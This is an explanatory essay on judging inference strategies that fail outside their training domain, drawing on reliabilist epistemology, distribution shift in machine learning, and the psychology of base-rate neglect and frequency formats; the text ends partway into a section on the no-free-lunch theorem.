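# When an inference method fails outside its training domain: standards of reliability and the classification of errors

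## What does it mean to use an inference strategy outside its training domain?

An inference strategy is a repeatable procedure that turns information into a belief, a prediction or an answer. Examples include a doctor's rule of thumb and a language model, which is a program trained on a large body of text to produce new text. Such strategies tend to work best on the kinds of cases they were developed on, and some fail badly elsewhere. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have asked whether such failures are due to a fault in the strategy or only to a bad choice of where to use it.

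Suppose a woman has lived for thirty years in one coastal town and can usually tell from the morning sky whether it will rain by evening. She moves to a valley far inland, reads the sky the same way, and is now often wrong. One neighbour concludes that she was never much of a forecaster, while another thinks she is a good forecaster on the coast. Although they agree on every fact about her record, they differ over which mornings should count in judging her skill.

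A strategy's reliability is the share of correct outputs it gives over a stated range of cases, so it depends on the range chosen, and a question about reliability is incomplete without one. The forecaster's method has one reliability for coastal mornings, another for valley mornings, and a third for all the mornings of her life.

### Training domain, proper domain, domain of use

A strategy's training domain is the range of cases on which a person learned it, natural selection shaped it, or engineers tuned it. For the forecaster, this is thirty years of mornings on the coast. Its domain of use is the range of cases someone actually applies it to, which for her has included the valley since she moved.

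A mechanism's proper domain is the range of cases that it has the function of processing. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber introduced the term in 1994 for mental modules, specialised devices in the mind that each handle one kind of task. Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and Relevance*, describes a module as accepting whatever meets certain input conditions. Everything that happens to meet them makes up the module's actual domain. Its proper domain is the category of things in the world about which it has the function of informing the organism. The input conditions pick out that category imperfectly, but well enough to be useful. Sperber means a biological function, but the purpose for which people built an instrument or a computer program can also serve as its function.

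Some insect-eating birds, for instance, can detect wasps, which are dangerous to eat. Sperber and Hirschfeld (2004), in *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity*, point out that hover flies, which are good food for these birds, have evolved black and yellow stripes that set off the same detector. The hover flies are false positives because they fall in the detector's actual domain but outside its proper one. False negatives also occur, as when a snake detector misses a snake that looks like a piece of wood.

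Face recognition shows how the training domain, the proper domain and the domain of use can differ. On Sperber and Hirschfeld's account, the human face-recognition module has the function of processing faces, but people also apply it to portraits, caricatures and masks. Suppose someone grew up in a small village and saw a few hundred faces there. The face of a visitor from another continent lies inside the module's proper domain, though it may be unlike anything in the villager's training domain. A carved mask lies outside the proper domain but inside the domain of use. If the villager cannot tell two visitors apart, the module has failed at its function. If the mask startles her in the dark, the module has responded to something it never had the function of processing. Both cases lie outside the training domain, but they justify different criticisms.

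A procedure's domain of use is similar to its actual domain, but narrower. *Ending the Rationality Wars* (Samuels, Stich and Bishop 2002) quotes Sperber's original definition of the actual domain, which includes all the information in the organism's environment that may satisfy the input conditions. The domain of use includes only the cases the procedure actually processes. A spam filter would accept a sonnet as input, but if nobody ever emails one, sonnets don't affect how well the filter works.

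### Process reliabilism and the range it leaves open

Process reliabilism is the best-known attempt to tie a belief's justification to the reliability of its source. In its simple form, which comes from *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979), a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman reached this principle by comparing examples. People regard beliefs based on wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation as unjustified, and these processes lead to error much of the time. Beliefs that come from perception, memory and good reasoning are generally true, and people regard them as justified.

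A "process" here is a procedure that maps inputs to outputs, so it is nearly the same thing as an inference strategy. It is a type of procedure rather than a single event in someone's head, because only a type can produce true beliefs 80% of the time. For Goldman, a process that sometimes errs can still justify the beliefs it produces, so a person can hold a justified belief that is false.

*Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026), a recent survey, explains that the principle leaves open how reliable a process must be and in which situations. Reliabilists usually count a process as reliable if a high proportion of the beliefs it forms in the relevant situations are true. Not specifying how high the proportion must be is fairly harmless. Goldman held that the ordinary concept of justification is vague about this, so a theory of it may be vague too, just as nobody expects a definition of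 "tall" to give a cut-off in centimetres.

The range of situations matters more, because a process can be reliable over one range and unreliable over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) calls the choice of range a crucial question for reliabilist theories. Some philosophers would count the situations close to the believer's own, and others would count those in which conditions are normal for the process. The encyclopedia also reports an objection by the philosopher Matthew Frise that the theory does not specify which years to count. His example is trusting the weather forecast, which is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago because forecasting has improved.

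Goldman saw part of the difficulty in 1979. He had defined reliability as a tendency to produce true beliefs, and he noted that "tendency" could mean either the actual long-run frequency of truth or the frequency across possible situations that never occur. He deliberately left this vague. People ordinarily assume, he wrote, that the frequency they have observed would roughly hold in the long run and in other realistic situations, so they don't need to distinguish the two meanings. That assumption fails outside the training domain. The frequency of true forecasts that the forecaster observed on the coast does not hold in the valley, and we can't tell from the ordinary concept, vague as Goldman left it, whether she is reliable.

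The restrictions that Goldman went on to consider do not help with the forecaster either. He imagined a world in which a benevolent demon makes wishes usually come true, so that wishful thinking would be a reliable process there. One reply is to accept that wishful thinkers in that world have justified beliefs. Another is to count only environments that nobody has rigged to fit or frustrate people's beliefs, and a third is to count only how the process performs in our own world. The last two replies exclude the demon's world by limiting the range of environments that count. But neither distinguishes the valley from the coast, since nobody has rigged the valley's weather and both places are in our world.

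### One strategy, many scores

Some simple arithmetic shows how much hangs on the range. Take a strategy that is right on 95% of familiar cases and on 40% of unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of its cases are unfamiliar, its overall reliability is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 85.5% + 4% = 89.5%.

If half of them are unfamiliar, it is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 47.5% + 20% = 67.5%.

The strategy would give any particular input the same output in both lines, and only the mix of cases differs. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases, the strategy's reliability is 95 − 55*u* per cent, so each increase of 0.1 in *u* lowers reliability by 5.5 percentage points.

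Suppose a process must be right at least 80% of the time to count as reliable. The strategy then qualifies only if *u* is below about 27%. On the simple form of reliabilism, two people who reason identically about the same familiar case could therefore differ in whether their beliefs are justified, because one of them meets more unfamiliar cases elsewhere. Someone who finds that absurd will want to count only familiar cases, which gives 95%, but that figure doesn't apply to a person facing an unfamiliar case, where the chance of a right answer is 40%.

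Which of two strategies is more accurate also depends on the mix of cases. A second strategy that is right on 80% of both familiar and unfamiliar cases is less accurate than the first when a tenth of the cases are unfamiliar (80% versus 89.5%), but more accurate when half are (80% versus 67.5%). Test scores are therefore little help in choosing between strategies unless the test's cases are described. Samuels and colleagues make the general point about vision, arguing that a visual system is reliable only relative to some environment or set of environments. An environment, in this sense, is a type of setting whose features, including the reasoner's own limits, affect how well a strategy performs.

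### Error, misapplication and defect

An error is a wrong output. A misapplication is the use of a strategy where it does not work, and a defect is a fault in the strategy itself. The same numbers show why one should not infer a defect from an error, though the inference is easy to make.

Suppose the strategy is used on 1,000 cases, 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar, and makes 45 errors on the familiar cases and 60 on the unfamiliar ones. The 45 errors don't involve misapplication, because the strategy works well on familiar cases. If 40% accuracy is too low to count as working, all 100 unfamiliar uses were misapplications, including the 40 that gave the right answer. Neither the number of errors nor the number of misapplications settles whether the strategy is defective. That judgment requires a standard for the strategy as a whole, such as its intended purpose or a better strategy that was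 available.

In discussing the dispute over human reasoning errors, Samuels and colleagues similarly distinguish between assessing single judgments and assessing the mechanisms behind them. They describe a view, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer adopted from work on vision, that a mechanism can be the best one possible under its constraints and still produce systematic illusions. Even regular, predictable errors are therefore weaker evidence of bad design than they seem, because they may result from a design that does better than any other on the cases that matter most.

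An error can also come from the input. Because nobody can expect a reasoning procedure to produce true beliefs from false premises, Goldman amended his principle to require only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that a sufficient proportion of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. A traveller who makes a valid deduction from a misprinted timetable arrives at the station at the wrong hour because of the misprint, not because of a fault in the deduction.

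Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is the expression of that capacity on a particular occasion, under constraints such as limited time or memory. A bookkeeper who knows how to multiply but gets a long product wrong at midnight still has the competence, and only her performance has failed. A strategy can also abstain, which means declining to answer or reporting that the case is beyond what it can settle.

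### When the cases change

Computer scientists can state the forecaster's problem precisely. In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples with the right answers, such as e-mails that people have marked as spam or genuine, instead of writing out the rule for the task. During training, the program adjusts itself until its own answers mostly match the right ones. People then use it on new cases and trust that these will resemble the examples. A distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs and which answers go with it. Distribution shift is a difference between the distributions in training and in use.

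The field has been careless with its words. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, listed half a dozen names for this one idea and found definitions of its subtypes that contradict each other. Their own scheme starts from a simple product. Call the input *x* and the right answer *y*. Then

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*).

P(*x*) describes how often each input occurs, and P(*y* | *x*) describes how probable each answer is given that input. Either factor can change while the other stays the same.

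In covariate shift, only P(*x*) changes, so the inputs differ but the right answer to each stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks like nothing in the training set. In concept shift, only P(*y* | *x*) changes, so the inputs look the same but the right answers to them differ. The forecaster may well face both. The valley has kinds of cloud that she never saw on the coast, and a red dawn, which meant rain on the coast, may be followed by a dry day in the valley.

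The strategy that scores 95% on familiar cases and 40% on unfamiliar ones is an example of covariate shift, because its accuracy on each kind of case stays the same while their proportions change. No single case has to be new for this to happen, since the unfamiliar share can rise from a tenth to a half with the same kinds of case. The term "out-of-distribution" applies to an individual case that is unlike the training cases in content, form, length or frequency. Under concept shift, the strategy's accuracy would fall below 95% on inputs that look familiar.

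Covariate shift and concept shift also call for different criticism. After covariate shift, one rule could have been right in both training and use, since the correct labels for photographs and for cartoons do not conflict. After concept shift there may be no such rule, because if the right answer to an input was A in training and is B in use, no fixed rule that uses only that input can be right both times. A critic then has to either name another input the strategy should have used, such as the place or the date, or fault the people who did not retrain it.

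The cause of the gap also matters. Moreno-Torres and colleagues identify two common causes. In one, the training examples were a biased sample, as when researchers survey students at their own university, who are easy to reach, and leave out prisoners. In the other, people use the program at a different time or place from the one in which it was trained. A biased sample is a fault in how someone built the strategy, which more care could have prevented, but a later change in the world may be nobody's fault.

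Real cases do not always fit neatly into one type. In medical diagnosis the disease causes the symptoms, so it is natural to track how common each disease is. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of patients with disease A and 30% of patients with disease B, and the two diseases are equally common. A patient with the symptom then has A with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If A falls to a fifth of cases, the probability drops to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), about 43%, and B becomes the better guess, even though each disease produces the symptom as often as before. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat this as a separate type, prior probability shift.

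Inputs and answers can also change together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside because they considered them rare and impossible to solve. But *Machine Learning Q and AI*, a more recent textbook, gives an everyday example: the wording and tricks of spam email change from year to year, and the definition of spam may change too.

Whether a change is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on how one describes the input. When hover flies with wasp stripes first appeared, a naturalist who classified insects by species would have recorded a covariate shift, because the flies were new inputs with their own correct labels. But birds detect wasps by their stripes. If the input is described as black and yellow bands, it stayed the same while the correct label for it changed, which is a concept shift.

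## Do people's errors on unfamiliar problems show that their reasoning is defective?

Since the early 1970s, psychologists in the heuristics and biases tradition, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded, have collected reasoning problems that most people get wrong. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and a bias is a tendency to err in one direction. Many of the problems concern probability and are unfamiliar at least in form, because few people outside a statistics class have to work out one percentage from two others. Critics have replied that such problems test the mind on material it never had to handle.

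### Two experiments on base rates

A base rate is how common something is in a population. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, determines how much weight to give the base rate when there is also evidence about an individual.

In a 1973 experiment that Samuels and colleagues describe, Kahneman and Tversky told one group of people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short sketch of each. A second group read the same text with the numbers reversed. Everyone then read five sketches, supposedly chosen at random from the hundred, and gave the probability that each person was an engineer. One sketch, of a man named Jack whose hobbies included carpentry and mathematical puzzles, fitted the stereotype of an engineer. Another described Dick as able, well motivated and popular with his colleagues, which gave no clue to his profession.

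Bayes' rule determines how far the two groups should have differed. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence.

Before reading a sketch, the odds that a person was an engineer were 30 to 70 in one group and 70 to 30 in the other, about 5.4 times higher. Both groups read the same sketches, so the odds they gave that Jack was an engineer should also have differed by a factor of 5.4. If people in the first group gave him an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1), people in the second should have given odds of nearly 22 to 1, or about 96%. But the base rates made almost no difference to people's answers. For Dick, whose sketch gave no evidence about his profession, the right answers were 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%.

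Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge by representativeness, meaning how well a description fits the stereotype of a group. Dick's description fits engineers and lawyers equally well, so people put the probability that he is an engineer at 50%.

The same people could use base rates when they had no other information. Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999) report in *Reason and Rationality* that the form ended with a question about someone chosen at random, with no sketch. The median answers were 30% and 70%, which matched the base rates.

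The other experiment used a medical problem. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Grayboys put it to faculty, staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease, if one knows nothing about the person's symptoms? The problem does not state how often the test detects the disease in those who have it, and the natural assumption is that it always does. Among 1,000 people:

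- 1 person has the disease and tests positive.
- 999 people are healthy, and 5% of them, about 50, also test positive.
- Of the 51 or so positive results, 1 is from a person with the disease, and 1/51 is about 2%.

Only 18% of the respondents gave an answer close to 2%, while 45% said 95%. The 95% answer doesn't account for how rare the disease is. It would be almost right if half of those tested were ill, because testing 1,000 people would then produce 500 true positives and 25 false ones, and 500/525 is about 95%.

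In *Rationality & Psychology*, Samuels and Stich (2004) rank the conclusions people have drawn from such results by how pessimistic they are. The mildest is that people's judgments on many problems regularly break the rules of good reasoning. A stronger one adds that this happens because people rely on heuristics such as representativeness. The most pessimistic is that people without training have no better tools than these heuristics. People's correct answers to the question without a sketch are only weak evidence against this last view, because reading off "30 out of 100" is much easier than combining a base rate with evidence about a person.

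### The same problem in frequencies

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby thought that people made errors on the medical problem because of its form. They are evolutionary psychologists, who hold that natural selection gave the mind many specialised modules. *Reason and Rationality*, by Samuels and colleagues, sets out Cosmides and Tooby's reasoning. Early humans never read a percentage, but they could remember that 5 of their last 20 hunts in the north canyon had succeeded. A count also preserves the sample size, which a percentage loses. Five successes in 20 hunts and one in 4 both come to 25%, but 20 hunts are better evidence. If natural selection produced a module for judging chances, they argued, it should take counts as input and give counts as output.

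Twenty-five Stanford undergraduates first answered the Harvard problem in its original wording. Three gave the correct answer, 2%, and 14 answered 95%. Then 50 Stanford students answered a version that used frequencies. It said that 1 out of every 1,000 Americans has the disease, that the test is positive for everyone who has it, and that 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people also test positive. The students had to imagine a random sample of 1,000 Americans and fill in how many of those who tested positive would have the disease, in the form "___ out of ___". On this version, 38 of the 50 (76%) got it right, compared with 12% on the original wording.

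Besides changing the format, the new version states that the test never misses a case, which the original leaves readers to assume, and asks them to picture a definite group of people. Cosmides and Tooby therefore ran further experiments to separate the effects of these changes. Asking for the answer as a frequency helped most, and giving the information as frequencies helped almost as much.

Asking about frequencies also reduces errors on a different kind of problem. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of those without statistical training, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When Klaus Fiedler repeated the experiment in 1988, 91% made this error. When he instead asked how many of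 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, only 22% made it.

Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a module that reasons well about probability but accepts only frequencies as input. On this view, percentages are outside the module's proper domain. Samuels and colleagues compare such a module to a pocket calculator, which is not faulty just because it has no keys for Roman numerals.

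The format does not explain why people neglect base rates instead of giving them too much weight. The calculator would give no answer to a sum in Roman numerals, whereas 14 of the 25 students gave the same wrong answer. As Samuels and colleagues point out, some other part of the mind must have produced that answer.

### Four standards for judging the same answer

In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, Samuels and colleagues identify four standards that researchers have used in this dispute. The most common is that good reasoning follows principles based on logic, probability theory and decision theory. Two others are accuracy in the mechanism's actual domain, which is roughly where it is used, and accuracy in its proper domain. The fourth is whether a mechanism is the best possible given its constraints, and it applies only to mechanisms, not to single judgments. The table shows how each standard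 applies to a doctor who answers 95% to the Harvard problem.

| Standard | What it requires | What follows for the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of logic and probability | Judgments that obey the rules | The answer breaks Bayes' rule |
| Accuracy in the domain of use | Mostly right answers on the cases people actually face | Depends on how often such problems arise in practice, and in what form |
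| Accuracy in the proper domain | Mostly right answers on the cases the mechanism has the function of processing | If percentages lie outside that domain, the error does not count against the mechanism |
| Best possible given constraints | No mechanism with the same limits would do better | The error is compatible with an optimal mechanism |

Gigerenzer's idea that an optimal mechanism can still produce illusions goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz and Richard Gregory, who worked on vision. Many different scenes can send the same light to the eye, so a visual system has to favour the most common ones. A system that assumes light comes from above will tell bumps from hollows correctly in most places, but it will always mistake a hollow lit from below for a bump. Without the assumption it would avoid this illusion, but it could no longer use shading to tell bumps from hollows in ordinary scenes.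 Samuels and colleagues give the real example of human colour vision, which is accurate where people usually live but very unreliable in car parks lit by mercury vapour lamps.

Samuels and colleagues argue that evolutionary psychologists and heuristics and biases researchers hardly disagree about human rationality, whichever standard is applied. When the standard is the rules of probability, evolutionary psychologists say that people reason better if problems are stated in frequencies, and Gigerenzer and his colleagues have taught people to convert percentages into frequencies. That makes sense only if people's earlier answers were worse by the same rules. On the heuristics and biases side, Kahneman and Tversky accept that heuristics often give the right answer, and they claim to have discovered the benefit of frequencies themselves.

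Evolutionary psychologists and heuristics and biases researchers both believe that some reasoning mechanisms are accurate in their actual domain and others are not. The evolutionary psychologists also make claims about proper domains, which the heuristics and biases researchers do not study. Heuristics and biases researchers can accept that some mechanisms are optimal given their constraints, since an optimal mechanism can still produce illusions. Samuels and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to careless wording, such as writing that people "rely on heuristics" without saying whether they do so always or only often.

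This argument is convincing as an account of what the researchers believe, but it does not settle which standard matters. Two people could accept every row of the table and still disagree about whether the doctor's reasoning is defective, because they care about different rows. A patient has reason to care about accuracy in the domain of use, since laboratories may well report results in percentages. A biologist who studies what natural selection produced will look at the proper domain. The agreement about proper domains is also weak, because one side has said nothing about them.

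There is also a dispute about what the rules of probability require. Gigerenzer has defended frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens within a class of cases. On that view, the probability that Linda in particular is a bank teller has no meaning, so no answer about her can break the rules. Samuels and colleagues reply that people who give a number in answer to a meaningless question are still making a mistake, because the right response to such a question, like "Is Linda taller than?", is puzzlement. They add that if people found the question meaningless and were only guessing, their answers should be more or less random, but most people make the same error.

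Some psychologists reject the search for a single standard. Brase (2014), in *The nature of thinking, shallow and deep*, argues that what counts as success differs from one area of life to another, so different kinds of thinking need different standards. His main example is the selection task, in which people see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Researchers have scored the same choices by formal logic, by the logic of permissions and obligations, by the information a card can be expected to provide, and by relevance. Brase thinks each mental mechanism follows a standard that suits the problem it evolved to solve, and that this standard breaks down on cases too far from that problem. This may describe the mind well, but it gives little help with unfamiliar problems, where such a standard is most likely to break down.

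### Cohen's argument and Stich's reply

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show that people's underlying competence in reasoning is irrational. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out this argument and rejects it.

Cohen relied on the distinction between competence and performance from Noam Chomsky's work on language. In *Reason and Rationality*, Samuels and colleagues explain that speakers may reject a grammatical sentence only because its nested clauses overload their short-term memory.

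Cohen's argument about reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The evidence for any principle of good reasoning is people's intuitions about particular inferences. Philosophers look for the simplest set of principles that fits most of these intuitions.
2. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence in reasoning has to start from the same intuitions and look for the simplest principles in the same way.
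3. The two theories will therefore be identical, so normal people's competence must match the principles of good reasoning.
4. When people reason badly, the fault lies in their performance, for example in a lapse of attention or memory.

If psychologists did find a different competence, Cohen wrote, this would only be evidence that the principles of good reasoning needed revising.

Stich objects that people may differ in their reasoning competence. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, and Stich finds no argument in Cohen that reasoning is more uniform, apart from a brief suggestion that competence in reasoning may be innate. If it varies, Cohen's method will produce several theories of good reasoning, and Cohen has to say which is correct. He could answer that each person's own competence is right for that person, but then a stupid inference would be acceptable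 whenever it followed from the reasoner's own rules. He could choose the majority's competence, but the majority can be wrong. For example, Stich thinks it very likely that most people ignore regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If they do, then most people infer badly.

Stich proposes that people judge an inference by the principles that experts in the relevant kind of reasoning would accept after reflection. He had developed this idea with the psychologist Richard Nisbett. By that standard the doctor who says 95% is reasoning badly, however many colleagues agree. Stich also thinks competence is largely learned, so education can improve it.

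How much people differ is uncertain. In 1985 Stich thought the experiments made large individual differences extremely plausible, but in 1999 he and his co-authors wrote that it was not clear whether such differences existed. His objection does not depend on whether they do. If everyone shared a competence that ignored base rates, Cohen would have to say that ignoring them was correct, but the calculation for the Harvard problem would still give 2%.

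Stich's own standard has difficulties too. It cannot rely on experts' first answers, because 85% of graduate students in Stanford's decision science programme made the same error about Linda as untrained people did. Experts can also disagree after reflection, as frequentists and their opponents do about the probability of single events, and then his standard gives no single answer.

The results with frequencies do not decide between Cohen and the pessimists. An error that mostly disappears when someone rewords the question looks like a performance error, which favours Cohen. But a pessimist can reply that a competence is missing a rule if it works for counts but fails for percentages.

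### Learning to infer

In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) observe that people give too little weight to base rates in some studies (base-rate neglect) and too little weight to new evidence in others (conservatism). A single fixed bias would not explain both errors.

Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the brain learns a shortcut that goes directly from a question to an approximate answer, because calculating each answer exactly with Bayes' rule would take too much time and effort. With experience, the brain tunes this shortcut to be as accurate as possible on the questions it usually meets. Because the shortcut has limited capacity, this makes it less accurate on rare questions. Computer scientists call this amortised inference, since the work done on earlier questions is reused for later ones. In *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*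 (2022), Gershman, who helped develop the theory, compares it to the way a child learning arithmetic moves from counting out sums to remembering the answers.

A made-up example shows how this could produce opposite errors. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it, and that 10% of those tested are ill. Out of 100 people, 8 are ill and test positive, and 18 are healthy and test positive, so a person who tests positive has an 8/26, or about 31%, chance of being ill.

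Suppose two people can each attend to only one of these numbers. Anna has mostly dealt with diseases that affect half of those tested. For those diseases, the chance of illness after a positive result on this test is exactly 80%, so she has learned to answer from the test alone, and she says 80% here too. Ben has mostly dealt with tests that were no better than a coin toss, so he has learned to ignore test results and answer from the base rate, and he says 10%. Anna's neglect of the base rate and Ben's neglect of the evidence are both shortcuts that worked on the problems they were used to. If only 1 in 20 of Anna's problems is like this one and she answers the rest exactly, her average error is about 2.5 percentage points.

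*The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* reports an experiment on whether the mix of problems that people receive affects their answers. People received different distributions of inference problems that all included the same test questions. Their answers to these questions differed depending on which distribution they had received. The wording and numbers in the test questions cannot explain the difference, because they were the same for everyone. Someone who applied one fixed procedure to each question separately would have given the same answers regardless of the other problems.

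The theory also fits Gershman's report that people's probability judgments are closer to Bayes' rule when the situation is believable, meaning that it resembles situations they often encounter. The rule itself applies equally to realistic and unrealistic situations.

A separate experiment in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* also found errors in opposite directions, though it was not a test of this theory. People received a series of signals and repeatedly estimated the probability that the underlying situation had changed. The researchers took the change in each person's estimate after a signal and subtracted the change required by Bayes' rule. A positive difference meant an overreaction and a negative one an underreaction.

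People tended to overreact when the signals were noisy and the situation was stable, with a 1% chance of change. In such a setting, the right revision can be tiny. For example, if the probability of a change is 1% and a signal is 1.5 times as likely after a change as before one, the probability should rise only to about 1.5%. Someone who raises it to 10% has overreacted by about 8.5 percentage points. Underreaction was more common in unstable settings. A person whose habits suited moderate noise and stability would make both errors, as the theory of learning to infer predicts. But a person who paid too little attention to how noisy or stable the setting was would also make both.

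If the theory is right, base-rate neglect results from a shortcut that works well elsewhere. Judging the shortcut requires knowing which problems the person usually faces and whether a better shortcut was possible with the same capacity. This makes it easier to test whether a mechanism is the best possible given its constraints, but it also makes that standard easier to abuse. Someone could excuse almost any error by assuming that the mind has a suitable limit, so the limit needs evidence independent of the error. Even if Anna's shortcut was the best available for her old problems, it is a poor one if most of her new patients have rare diseases and she does not adjust it.

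People may also handle some new situations by building a small probabilistic model of each one. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) compared people's judgments with those of a computer system that builds such models from descriptions in ordinary language. Across three experiments, the system's conclusions generally correlated well with people's, and the spread of its answers matched the spread of theirs about as closely as two groups of participants matched each other. This suggests that people's reasoning about new situations can be broadly Bayesian. However, the study compared people's judgments with what follows from the system's own models, so it does not show that people's answers were correct, or that the same people would have answered 2% to the Harvard problem.

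## Must a good strategy be reliable in every domain?

Anna's shortcut of answering from the test result alone worked well for common diseases and badly for rare ones. A demanding critic could say that a good strategy would have worked for both. The strictest version of this demand is reliability in every logically possible domain, which a theorem from machine learning shows no strategy that learns from examples can achieve. Philosophers have defended two weaker versions. One requires a strategy to be reliable over a wide range of the problems a person can expect to face. The other requires reliability across the environments compatible with a person's experience.

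### Robust reliability

In *Strategic Reliabilism*, Bishop and Trout (2008) set out a theory of good reasoning. They rank a person's reasoning strategies by how reliable they are over a wide range of problems, how little time they take, and how much those problems matter to that person.

A person can expect to face certain problems where she lives and works, some more often than others. The ones that a given strategy applies to make up its expected range, and the strategy's reliability over that range is its reliability score. Nobody can check every problem, so researchers have to test the strategy on a representative sample, which gives its observed reliability score.

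Bishop and Trout's example is Susan, who has to predict which applicants will succeed in graduate school. She might give a lot of weight to letters of recommendation and almost none to the quality of an applicant's undergraduate institution, while a colleague weighs the evidence differently. Suppose both test their methods on the old application files of 200 students whose results the department knows. Susan is right about 130 (an observed score of 65%) and her colleague about 144 (72%), so his method is better for this department. If the department starts to recruit from abroad, the expected range changes and both scores are out of date. In this respect the theory resembles ecological rationality, which judges a strategy by how well it fits an environment.

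A robust strategy is reliable across many environments. Robustness depends on scope, which is larger when a strategy applies to more problems, and on consistency, which is higher when its reliability varies little between kinds of problem. Only kinds that a person can tell apart before using the strategy count towards consistency. Bishop and Trout, too, use the example of colour vision. Suppose someone judges colours correctly 98% of the time in daylight and 60% of the time under artificial light, and makes a quarter of her judgments under artificial light. Her overall score is

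0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 60% = 73.5% + 15% = 88.5%.

If she abstains under artificial light, her score rises to 98%, but she gets no answer in a quarter of cases and has to check the lighting every time. Bishop and Trout accept that people often have to give up scope to gain consistency, but offer no formula for deciding when this is worthwhile. If she could not tell the two kinds of light apart, she could not choose to abstain only under artificial light, and her vision would count as consistent despite its errors there.

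The philosopher Ram Neta objects that only reliability should count, so a brilliant philosopher who reasons reliably about insignificant questions is an excellent reasoner. Bishop and Trout reply with the case of a man obsessed with the distance between his shoelaces. His conclusions may be reliable, but he walks in front of cars and forgets to eat, and they deny that he reasons as well as Darwin did. The example shows a fault in the man's choice of problems, not in his way of estimating distances, which might work just as well for someone with a better use for it.

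Another philosopher, Jonathan Weinberg, objected that researchers can work out these costs and benefits for only a few reasoning tasks. Bishop and Trout answer that rival theories are no easier to apply, since it is extraordinarily hard to check, for instance, whether a belief coheres with everything else a person believes. The comparison is fair, but the difficulty is worse for unfamiliar problems, because an observed score requires a sample of problems with known answers, and nobody yet has one for a new kind of problem.

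Stich questions whether good reasoning has to be reliable at all. He cites research by Shelley Taylor and her colleagues in which unrealistic optimism helped patients with HIV cope and slowed the infection. He suggests that Bishop and Trout's own principles imply that good reasoning will be unreliable in some domains. They reply that good reasoning tends to produce good results but does not always do so. A false belief can benefit a patient without being the product of good reasoning.

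Bishop and Trout also require that people acquire their strategies through a process that tends to produce reliable ones. If a brain lesion happened to give someone a reliable strategy, that would not be enough to make her an excellent reasoner.

### Transglobal reliability

A strategy can also be reliable by luck because it happens to suit the place where someone uses it. Suppose a newcomer to the forecaster's town sees rain follow a red dawn twice and concludes that red dawns always bring rain. The forecaster holds the same belief, but only after comparing thirty years of dawns. The rule is equally accurate for both of them on the coast.

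Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, propose a standard that can separate the two. On their account, a belief is objectively justified only if the process that produced it is transglobally reliable, meaning reliable across a wide range of the global environments compatible with people's experience. A global environment is a whole world that someone might inhabit, whereas a town or a valley is a local environment within one. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman contrasts this standard, which counts uses of a process in other possible worlds, with the more usual assumption that only uses in the actual world matter.

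Jumping to a general rule after two cases would lead to errors in a great many worlds, so the newcomer's process fails the test. The forecaster's process passes, because keeping long records and revising the rule when the records change would do well in any world with fairly regular weather. It still passes after she moves to the valley if she starts new records there. This verdict depends on describing her process as learning from records, since just reading red dawns would be as local as the newcomer's process. The standard also fits common intuitions about the new evil demon problem, since a person whose experiences a demon has faked can still use transglobally reliable processes.

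Henderson and Horgan hold that which processes are suitable for humans depends on contingent facts about human cognition, so they do not expect people to reason like ideal beings. The main objection is that even ordinary perception may fail their test. For example, the visual system's assumption that light comes from above would mislead people in a world where the ground glowed. Few people would conclude that someone on Earth who sees a bump is therefore unjustified in believing it is there. Vision's success on Earth is also not an accident, because natural selection shaped vision there.

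Defenders of the standard can reply that other mental processes regulate vision, for example by making a person distrust her eyes after a few stumbles. In the world with glowing ground, people would learn to read shadows the other way round. Vision regulated this way is therefore reliable in many more worlds than vision with a fixed assumption. The reply works for errors that people can notice and correct, but it makes the justification of what someone sees on Earth depend on an ability to relearn that she may never use.

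The phrase "a wide range" is also imprecise. There are infinitely many possible environments, and a process that works in infinitely many of them may also fail in infinitely many. We therefore need a measure of how much each environment counts. Equal weighting, which may seem impartial, gives every method of learning the same score.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains results that he and others published in the 1990s. In the version for learning, an algorithm receives some inputs with their correct labels and then predicts the labels of other inputs. Averaged equally over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, every algorithm has the same expected error on those other inputs. This holds when an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, but not for every way of scoring.

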